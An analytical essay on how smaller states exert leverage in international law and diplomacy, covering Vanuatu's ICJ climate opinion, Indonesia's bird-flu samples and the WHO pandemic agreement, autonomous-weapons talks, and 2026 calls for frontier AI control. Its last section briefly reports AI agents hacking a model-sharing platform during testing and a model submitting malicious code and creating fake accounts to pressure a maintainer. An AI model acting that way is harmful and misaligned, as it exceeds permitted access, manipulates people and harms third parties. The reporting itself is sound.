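In February 2026 Vanuatu circulated a draft resolution to put the opinion into practice. Early versions proposed an international register of climate damage and a possible mechanism for handling claims. According to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), the United States organised a pressure campaign to make Vanuatu withdraw the draft. Vanuatu continued, but after eleven rounds of consultations the text no longer included the register or the mechanism. ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*, an analysis from a Russian legal research centre, suggests that the cuts were needed to win over European governments. The American campaign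 may have mattered less than the need for European support, since nearly all the European countries then voted yes while the United States still voted no.

On 20 May the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. Its voting record shows that the largest emitters were divided. China voted for the resolution, India abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it, as did Saudi Arabia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Liberia and Yemen. Türkiye, which was about to host COP31, also abstained.

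The opponents had different complaints. The American delegate said the duty to prevent harm to the climate was legally wrong and intruded on each country's energy policy. India complained that the text did not mention climate finance. Algeria and other developing countries, many of them oil producers, had proposed an amendment adding the Paris Agreement's provisions on finance. The Alliance of Small Island States wanted the money but opposed the amendment because it feared that one change would reopen the whole text. The Assembly rejected the amendment, together with another on energy, by 91 votes to 53.

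Australia and Canada voted for the resolution with reservations. Australia said its support did not extend to every part of the court's opinion, and Canada said the resolution's account of the opinion was incomplete and at times inaccurate.

The resolution asks the UN Secretary-General for a report on ways to improve compliance, to be delivered during the session that opens in September 2027. The report is not to assign responsibility to any state. The Assembly will return to the subject in the following session. Climate Rights International (2026), a campaign group, complained that opponents had weakened the Secretary-General's ability to judge whether countries were complying. At COP31 in November, Vanuatu asked for a main decision that welcomed the opinion (PINA, *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31*, 2026), but the conference ended without one.

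### Use in national courts

Judges in several countries have cited the opinion more readily than diplomats have acted on it. In September 2025 Canada's Federal Court wrote that the opinion could influence how Canadian courts interpret domestic law. The court still struck out a claim by Wet'suwet'en chiefs as too broad, but allowed them to amend it.

In January 2026 a court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to strengthen its climate policy and protect the residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court used the ICJ's opinion to interpret Dutch obligations but based much of its ruling on European human rights law. The opinion mattered more in Paris in June, when a court told the oil company TotalEnergies to include the emissions from burning its products in the risk plan that French law requires. The company had argued that climate duties bind only states.

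Taipei Times' *Climate hopes shift from politics to the courts* (2026) reports that both rulings are under appeal. Governments can also change the law, as New Zealand's did to block a Māori activist's lawsuit against six companies. The opinion is likely to have the least effect in the United States, where nearly two-thirds of the world's climate cases are under way and courts have been ambivalent about ICJ opinions, according to a Reuters analysis carried by ThePrint.

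### Why Vanuatu succeeded

Vanuatu needed a majority in the Assembly, which it spent more than three years building. It did not have to persuade any large emitter to accept the Court's authority, or prove that it had a dispute with one. The Marshall Islands went to court alone, and most of the states it sued could refuse to appear.

The choice of route only partly explains the different results, because the campaigners of the 1990s also asked for an advisory opinion and got a tied vote on their main question. The law was more favourable on climate. Nearly every government had joined the climate treaties and accepted the science behind them, whereas several nuclear powers had openly threatened for decades to use nuclear weapons if attacked. On climate, the judges could also agree that countries had a duty to make an effort without deciding whether any country had done enough. De Brum's request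 was much more demanding, because he wanted the Court to find named governments in breach and order them to act.

The opinion Vanuatu won makes compensation legally possible, but an island state can get it from another state at the ICJ only if that state consents to the court's jurisdiction, an obstacle the Marshall Islands also faced. The United States withdrew its standing declaration of consent in the 1980s, and China and Russia have none. Island states can still use the opinion in negotiations and hope that national courts apply it. *A tool for turbulent times?* (Bauer, Makomere and Mbeva, 2026) recommends treating it as a tool for climate diplomacy, not a substitute for it.

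Governments have sometimes changed course after an opinion they disliked. In 2019 the Court advised Britain to give up the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claims. Britain rejected the advice at first but later negotiated their return with Mauritius. That dispute concerned a few small islands and one military base, which Britain hoped to keep using. No court can make the large emitters cut emissions fast enough for 1.5 °C, which would cost them far more than giving up the islands would cost Britain.

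## Indonesia's virus samples and the pandemic agreement

Around the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Rich countries urgently needed the samples, which gave Indonesia leverage that Vanuatu, with only a legal and moral case, did not have. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which manufacturers have promised WHO about 11 per cent of their vaccine in a future flu pandemic. Developing countries now want similar terms for other diseases. Governments are still arguing over those terms, so no country can yet sign the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in 2025.

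### From sample to vaccine

Flu viruses mutate constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For more than fifty years, countries had sent them free of charge to WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network. Irwin's *Indonesia, H5N1, and Global Health Diplomacy* describes how laboratories in Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia analysed the samples, WHO chose the most threatening strains, and companies made vaccines against them. Scientists also used the samples to check whether a virus was becoming resistant to drugs or spreading more easily.

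No treaty governed the virus-sharing network, and a country that sent samples gained no right to any vaccine. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) reports that companies made 250 to 300 million doses a year, mostly for people in rich countries. A WHO official quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007) called this market a "north-north process". Many poor countries did not vaccinate against ordinary flu, so they had little reason to complain.

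By the end of 2007 Indonesia had 116 known human cases of H5N1 bird flu, more than any other country, and over 80 per cent of the patients had died. The virus rarely passed between people, but governments feared that it would mutate to spread easily, and those that could afford to began stockpiling drugs and vaccines.

### Indonesia's refusal

When Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, tried to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu in 2005, she found that countries without a single human case had already bought up the supply. In 2006 a journalist told her that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) points out that, under WHO's own guidelines, samples should not leave the network without the consent of the country they came from. WHO also acknowledged that some patent applications covered modified versions of shared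 viruses.

Indonesia's position was a very clear case of issue-specific power. In a later book, which Elbe quotes, Supari wrote, "I had nothing. My country is not a superpower." But she did control the virus samples, and when she learned that the Indonesian strain was more virulent than others, and so more useful for a vaccine, she was pleased because it meant "bargaining power".

In February 2007 WHO offered to upgrade a laboratory and supply as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. Supari turned this down because she wanted a right to vaccines rather than charity. By November Indonesia was insisting on a standard contract for every sample that left the country. The contract would let foreign laboratories use the sample for diagnosis but require Indonesia's permission to make a vaccine from it.

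Many developing countries took Indonesia's side. In March 2007 health ministers from 18 Asia-Pacific countries issued a declaration in Jakarta calling for better access to vaccines, according to Malaysiakini's *Furthering the common good*. Thailand, Brazil and India also backed Indonesia, as did the Non-Aligned Movement in May 2008. But none of these countries stopped sharing its own samples. Indonesia sent a few in 2007 and none in 2009.

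WHO's members responded in May 2007 with a resolution asking the organisation to plan a vaccine stockpile, fairer distribution and new terms for sharing viruses. The United States accepted that access to vaccines was a legitimate concern but did not want to tie it formally to the sharing of samples. Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, wrote that "world health should not be the subject of barter". He feared that once free sharing stopped, the demands would never end.

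Indonesia and the United States also disagreed about the law. Indonesia relied on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which lets states control access to genetic material on their territory, including microbes. In *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, Fidler (2008) objects that the convention was meant to help countries benefit from species they had conserved, a purpose that does not fit bird flu. The United States relied on the revised International Health Regulations, which require countries to report "public health information" to WHO. But the regulations took effect only in June 2007, and they do not expressly require countries to share samples. An earlier draft had listed "information" and "samples" separately, which suggests that the negotiators did not think one included the other. Fidler concludes that the legal arguments may have mattered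 less than the fact that Indonesia had the samples.

### What the 2011 framework requires

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, after four years of talks. The 2009 swine flu pandemic probably helped them agree, because rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, much as Supari had predicted.

Under the framework, countries send flu viruses that might cause a pandemic to WHO's network. Laboratories in the network pass them on under a standard agreement and are not supposed to seek patents on them. A company that wants the material must sign WHO's *SMTA 2* contract. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, reserving some for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing their technology to manufacturers in developing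 countries.

Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, mainly to improve preparedness in countries with weak health systems. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework has collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and produced more than 100 signed contracts. Besides the 11 per cent of future vaccine production, the contracts secure up to five million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

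Eleven per cent of production would help, but it would not cover most of the people who need it. In 2009 consultants estimated that the world could make 2.5 billion doses in the first year of an H5N1 pandemic. WHO's share would have been about 275 million, or one dose for every 18 of the five billion people who Garrett and Fidler estimated had little protection. Production capacity has grown since then. There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver on time. The contracts also do not stop a government from banning exports, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021.

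Still, developing countries had wanted better access to flu vaccine before 2006 but got very little. The infectious disease researcher Peter Horby says in *One world, one health* that Indonesia's objection had a positive impact because it "forced people to think about equitable sharing".

### The Pandemic Agreement

The 2011 framework covers only influenza, so when Covid-19 arrived no company had a similar duty to share its vaccines. Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. In March 2021, leaders of 25 countries endorsed the idea, including those of Fiji, Costa Rica, Kenya and Indonesia. Precious Matsoso of South Africa and Roland Driece of the Netherlands chaired most of the talks, and Anne-Claire Amprou of France replaced Driece in 2024.

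European governments wanted better surveillance and faster reporting of outbreaks. African governments replied that countries which report outbreaks need something in return. They were aggrieved that many countries had banned flights from southern Africa within days of South African scientists promptly reporting the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021. Throughout the talks, African states and other developing countries refused to accept a treaty on surveillance without a system for sharing vaccines and drugs.

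The talks missed their first deadline, in May 2024, but a year later WHO's members adopted the Agreement. In committee, 124 countries had voted for it and none against, with 11 abstentions. Article 12 says that in a pandemic, participating manufacturers will aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests as they produce them. They must donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. Developing countries kept the 20 per cent figure, which had been in the drafts since early 2023, though it ended up as a target. They also had to leave the details of the system to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". According to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, the Agreement opens for signature only once countries have adopted that annex.

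The United States had left the talks by then. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Its departure removed a likely opponent of binding terms but made the Agreement less valuable, since many of the largest drug companies are American. They can still sign contracts with WHO, but their government has no duty to help. Since late 2025 the United States has also sought health agreements with individual African governments that link aid to the sharing of samples, which leaves governments that accept these terms with less to bargain with in Geneva.

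### When a sequence can replace a sample

Controlling virus samples is worth less than it was in 2006, because scientists can often work from a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can send as a computer file. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine without a sample, using a sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online. The 2011 contracts apply to companies that receive physical material from WHO's network, so a company that downloads a sequence instead may never have to sign one.

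Indonesia announced in 2008 that it would share H5N1 sequences while still withholding samples. It used GISAID, a new database whose users agree to consult whoever supplied the data before publishing or making intellectual property agreements. Irwin notes that sequences alone are a limited guide to how a virus will evolve, so the samples still had some value.

A virus is also difficult to monopolise because it spreads. In 2016 Brazil's benefit-sharing laws delayed access to samples of the Zika virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that Zika then reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect their own. Supari had a similar worry about Indonesia's samples, and her government shut out a US Navy laboratory in Jakarta that she suspected of letting them leave the country.

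Sequence data is now one of the hardest issues in the talks on the annex. If companies can download sequences anonymously, WHO cannot tell which of them used a country's data, so it cannot enforce any payment. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would make sharing benefits a condition of access from the start. Many of these states belonged to the Africa Group or the Group for Equity, a cross-regional coalition of 33 countries that includes Indonesia, Brazil, India and China. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that such contracts could slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to other sources of data.

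*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the models for the PABS system that the African states and the EU each put forward in July 2026. Both would give each sample an identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that others could trace the sample's origin and use. Under the African model, countries or regions would keep the samples and raw data, and manufacturers would have to accept a data-use agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The EU model would connect the existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access.

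The African model would give countries more control over outbreaks on their own territory, but it cannot stop a company from getting a similar sequence from a country outside the system. At the opening of the November 2026 talks, Pakistan argued that a sequence being available somewhere is not the same as "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is a fair point about surveillance, since scientists need a steady supply of new sequences to follow an epidemic, but it is less convincing about vaccines, because one good sequence may be enough to start work. At the same meeting Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, said that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, which was Supari's argument in 2007.

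Governments had meant to finish the annex by May 2026 but gave themselves another year. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more rounds are due between January and March, before WHO's members meet in May 2027. Negotiators have not settled even basic definitions, including whether the annex should leave out influenza, which the 2011 framework already covers (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Once the annex is ready, 60 countries must ratify the Agreement before it takes effect.

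### The danger of withholding samples

Garrett and Fidler called Indonesia's refusal "potentially dangerous" because scientists need to examine each new virus for mutations that would let it spread between people. Estimates of deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic range from 50 to 100 million. If H5N1 had begun to spread in Indonesia in 2007, a delay in recognising it could have cost lives worldwide, first in Indonesia. Supari and other Indonesian officials defended the decision in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008) on grounds of sovereignty, transparency and fairness between rich and poor countries. Those are good reasons to change the system, but they do not make the refusal less dangerous.

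H5N1 did not start a pandemic, but that may have been luck. The 2009 pandemic came from a different virus, first identified in North America. Suppose that withholding samples raised the chance of a pandemic with 50 million deaths by one in 10,000. That would mean 5,000 additional expected deaths. If fairer sharing of vaccines would save 1 per cent of the victims of a future pandemic of that size, and the chance of such a pandemic were 1 per cent, it would save an expected 5,000 lives. Nobody knows the real figures, so Indonesia's decision may have been worth the risk, but people in other countries bore part of that risk without having any say.

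Indonesia could have reduced the danger by continuing to share samples for surveillance and refusing only their commercial use. It moved towards this position in November 2007 with its proposed contract, which the United States opposed because it thought the terms would discourage companies from developing vaccines. After that, Indonesia was not solely to blame for the stand-off. In the current talks, developing countries have mostly used a safer kind of pressure, withholding their agreement to the annex instead of their samples. The drawback is that nobody has to supply the promised 20 per cent until the annex is finished.

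## Autonomous weapons and the option of leaving a consensus forum

In the talks on autonomous weapons, the majority gains little by holding out for better terms, because Russia and the United States are willing to go without a treaty. Developing countries have more leverage in the pandemic talks, where rich countries want an agreement. The autonomous weapons talks have run under a consensus rule since 2013, and in November 2026 they again failed to produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Canada left the same forum over landmines in 1996, as did Norway over cluster munitions in 2007, and each had a treaty within two years. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must now decide whether to leave too, although the main producers would probably not join the resulting treaty.

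### How Canada and Norway got their treaties

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 member states, which add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In May 1996 they tightened the protocol on landmines, for example by requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable, but a ban had no chance of reaching consensus.

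That October Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted a ban. Fifty governments endorsed a declaration, and others came as observers. On the last day Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting every country to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote the draft, and a core group that included Norway, South Africa and Mexico worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to recruit supporters.

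The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could take part fully, and the conference could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States made several demands, including an exception for Korea and the option of a nine-year delay. In a consensus forum, the other governments would have had to accept some of these or leave without a treaty. In Oslo they refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. More than 120 states signed it in December.

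Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. After the CCW declined to negotiate a ban in November 2006, Norway held a conference in February 2007 at which 46 governments promised a treaty by the end of 2008. They finished it in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. To keep the support of NATO members, the drafters let them fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions.

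### What the bans changed

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013. New wars pushed the number back up to about 17 a day in 2024.

Some countries outside the treaties also changed their behaviour. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped. The United States joined neither treaty, but it made no new anti-personnel mines for decades after 1997, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. But this restraint broke down in the war in Ukraine. Russia, which also belongs to neither treaty, has laid huge numbers of mines there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024.

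Some members have also left. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland and Poland in early 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means of defence. Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

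The departures support critics who said a ban without the great powers would disadvantage only its members. But more than 150 countries remain in the landmine treaty, and those that left were unusually exposed to invasion by a country that had never joined.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The talks cover only weapons, not civilian frontier AI.

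The CCW's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They set up a group of government experts in 2016 and endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding.

Progress required consensus, which was often hard to reach even on procedure. The convention's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. The experts met for only ten days a year, but their Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, gave them a working draft, known as the rolling text. A cross-regional group of states then declared it a "sufficient basis for negotiations", as Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* records. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the text,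 66 of them members of the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

Much of this support came from work outside Geneva. About a third of the UN's members, including many small states, do not belong to the CCW. Costa Rica therefore held a conference for Latin America and the Caribbean in February 2023, at which more than 30 governments called for a binding treaty. Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone hosted similar meetings for their regions. Austria invited all countries to a conference in Vienna in April 2024, and 144 attended.

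Austria also took the issue to the UN General Assembly. The table gives the votes in its First Committee.

| Vote | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Set up consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Urged the CCW to finish its draft elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
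| 2026 | Called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The majority hardly changed, although each resolution called for more than the last. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but in October 2026 it joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in voting no.

### What Russia and the United States argue

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, says that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the laws of war, and lists ways to reduce risks. Brazil complained that the report left out topics covered in earlier drafts, including whether the weapons are reliable and predictable and whether their actions can be traced afterwards. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

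Both great powers explained their positions a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans must keep control but wanted each state to decide how.

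The American delegate praised the report and said the group needed more time because it had not settled how existing rules apply to these weapons, or when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States suggested a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

The question about modified weapons is difficult because a government may approve a drone that only follows a pilot's commands, then install software that lets the drone choose its own targets. But the United States also opposed making any of the answers binding, and needing extra time does not explain why. Russia's argument is more consistent, since a country that thinks the present law is enough has no reason to negotiate more. Jurist reports that most governments disagree with Russia because they believe the laws of war were not written for automated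 targeting. If each state decides for itself what human control means, the common rule could permit almost anything.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference about every five years, and two proposals were ready before this one. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Magnus Løvold's reports are the most detailed account of the negotiations, but they are not neutral, because he writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

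On 23 October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end (Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026)). At a New York forum that six governments co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials had called for treaty negotiations (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

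Russia first raised a procedural objection. It wanted observers, above all the European Union, to speak only at the end of the day, and it wanted any member to be able to stop them if they became political. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that this dispute prevented two smaller CCW meetings from adopting an agenda in the week before the conference.

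When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. Delegates then continued in informal closed meetings, without the observers. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, and a clear majority supported the 2028 protocol. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that wanted a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

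Even so, the majority gave up most of the proposal in less than two days. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes to the text.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every key word in dispute; "consider and formulate" was one alternative to "negotiate" |
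| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. Russia also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. The expert group will work until 2028 and will decide whether to recommend a binding protocol only after drafting the text.

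Losing the word "elaborate" may have been the supporters' smallest concession. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the UN adopted that convention five years later. The supporters lost more by giving up any mention of prohibitions and the word "protocol", which would have meant binding rules. But they got a two-year limit instead of the five years the United States wanted.

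Other countries besides Russia and the United States resisted binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that these included Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, Stanciuc reports. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. A Brazilian diplomat said that the treaty's supporters had softened their position because they feared leaving with no agreement. In Oslo in 1997, by contrast, supporters of a landmine ban could have adopted a treaty without their opponents' consent.

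The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

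### Stay, go to the General Assembly, or negotiate alone

Supporters of a treaty can stay in the CCW until 2028 and try to turn the new instrument into a protocol. This keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, but any of them can veto the result. Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can require a special conference to consider a new protocol. A single state could not then block the start of talks, but it might still be able to block the final text, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the original convention, which was by consensus.

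They could also ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, as other non-nuclear states did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. Even if 51 of the 163 states that voted yes in October switched to no, the vote would be 112 to 56, exactly the two-thirds needed for an important question. But those 163 states voted to ask the CCW to negotiate, and some would object to moving the talks.

The Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to three. The United States voted yes and signed, though President Trump later renounced the signature. China abstained but joined in 2020, and Russia has not joined.

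Finally, one government could invite willing states to negotiate separately, as Canada and Norway did. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare such a process. This would be the quickest way to get strong rules, but it would need a host willing to annoy its allies, and none has come forward.

In September, several influential states opposed leaving the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks would deepen divisions, even though a South African diplomat had chaired the landmine negotiations in Oslo. India and South Korea also argued against splitting the work between forums. Brazil still considered the CCW the best route but said it could not wait indefinitely. Some of these positions may have changed after the failure in November.

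### A strong treaty without the producers, or a weak one with them

Singapore's delegate made the clearest case against a treaty among only the willing states. He said a binding treaty would be the "gold standard" but would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out.

Suppose, to illustrate the choice with invented numbers, that the members of a strong treaty own 20 per cent of the world's autonomous weapons, and that the treaty prevents 90 per cent of the harm those weapons would do. It then prevents 18 per cent of all the harm, and a weak treaty that every country joined would do better if it prevented more than that. But if the strong treaty also led outsiders to cut the harm from their own weapons by a tenth, the total would rise to 26 per cent. Which treaty does better therefore depends heavily on whether a treaty influences states that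 refuse to join it.

The landmine ban influenced some states that never joined it, but a ban on autonomous weapons is less likely to do so. Few generals thought that anti-personnel mines would decide a war, while many now expect autonomous drones to, partly because an enemy cannot stop them by jamming a pilot's radio signal. Mines are also easy to recognise, whereas an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, so outsiders would struggle to tell who was breaking the rules, or to shame them for it. The landmine campaign could also show the public thousands of survivors, but autonomous weapons are not yet in wide use.

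Weak rules can be worth having if they include the weapons' producers. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all rejected the landmine ban but belong to the CCW protocol of 1996, so they have accepted some limits on mines. A protocol on autonomous weapons that required tests, legal reviews and a human accountable for each attack could do similar good. However, the instrument that governments will now draft may not be binding, and Russia wants each state to decide what form human control takes.

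The 1996 protocol and the landmine ban exist side by side, so governments do not necessarily have to choose between a CCW protocol and a stricter ban, but they did choose over cluster munitions. In 2011 the United States proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, and said that this would cover more than two million of its own. Russia, China and India supported such a protocol. About fifty states, many of them members of the 2008 ban, refused because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. They protected their stricter standard, but the large owners could still keep their oldest and least reliable stocks.

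The treaty's supporters could avoid a similar clash by staying in the CCW while preparing a stricter text elsewhere. If the talks fail in 2028, the supporters would have a draft ready, much as the seismologists had a monitoring system ready when the nuclear powers finally wanted a test ban. The threat of a rival treaty might also make the CCW talks more productive, but probably only with governments such as France and Germany, which want some kind of agreement. Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition bans and could ignore another treaty too, so they have little reason to fear one.

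## The 2026 calls for international control of advanced AI

The talks on autonomous weapons do not cover civilian frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Middle states have taken up that subject separately. On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models with 18 other countries, and on 9 November France secured support from governments and AI companies for a Paris Declaration on AI safety. Neither text is binding, and the United States and China signed neither.

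American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, and the best models that anyone can download come from China. Other countries had new reasons to worry about these models in 2026. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm resulted.

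Governments had tried before to get safety promises from AI companies, mostly at summits. South Korea and Britain hosted one in May 2024. There, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 countries and the EU also agreed there to work out which risks would be too severe to accept. The governments hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit set no common limits, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

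### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long and contains three requests. The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution.

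The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, which cannot impose a legal duty on themselves. Only governments can do that, and the leaders did not ask them to. The European Union's AI Act already requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed anything.

| Region | Signatories at launch |
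|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain; also the European Commission |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Americas | Canada |

Reports differ on how many countries signed. There were 22 signatures at launch, but two were from Finland's president and prime minister, and one was from Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. That leaves 20 countries, the figure given in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Aguirre's figure of 22 countries seems to be a count of signatures. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports "more than 20". The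 next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, so either another country had joined overnight or Finland was counted twice. The list stayed open to other leaders.

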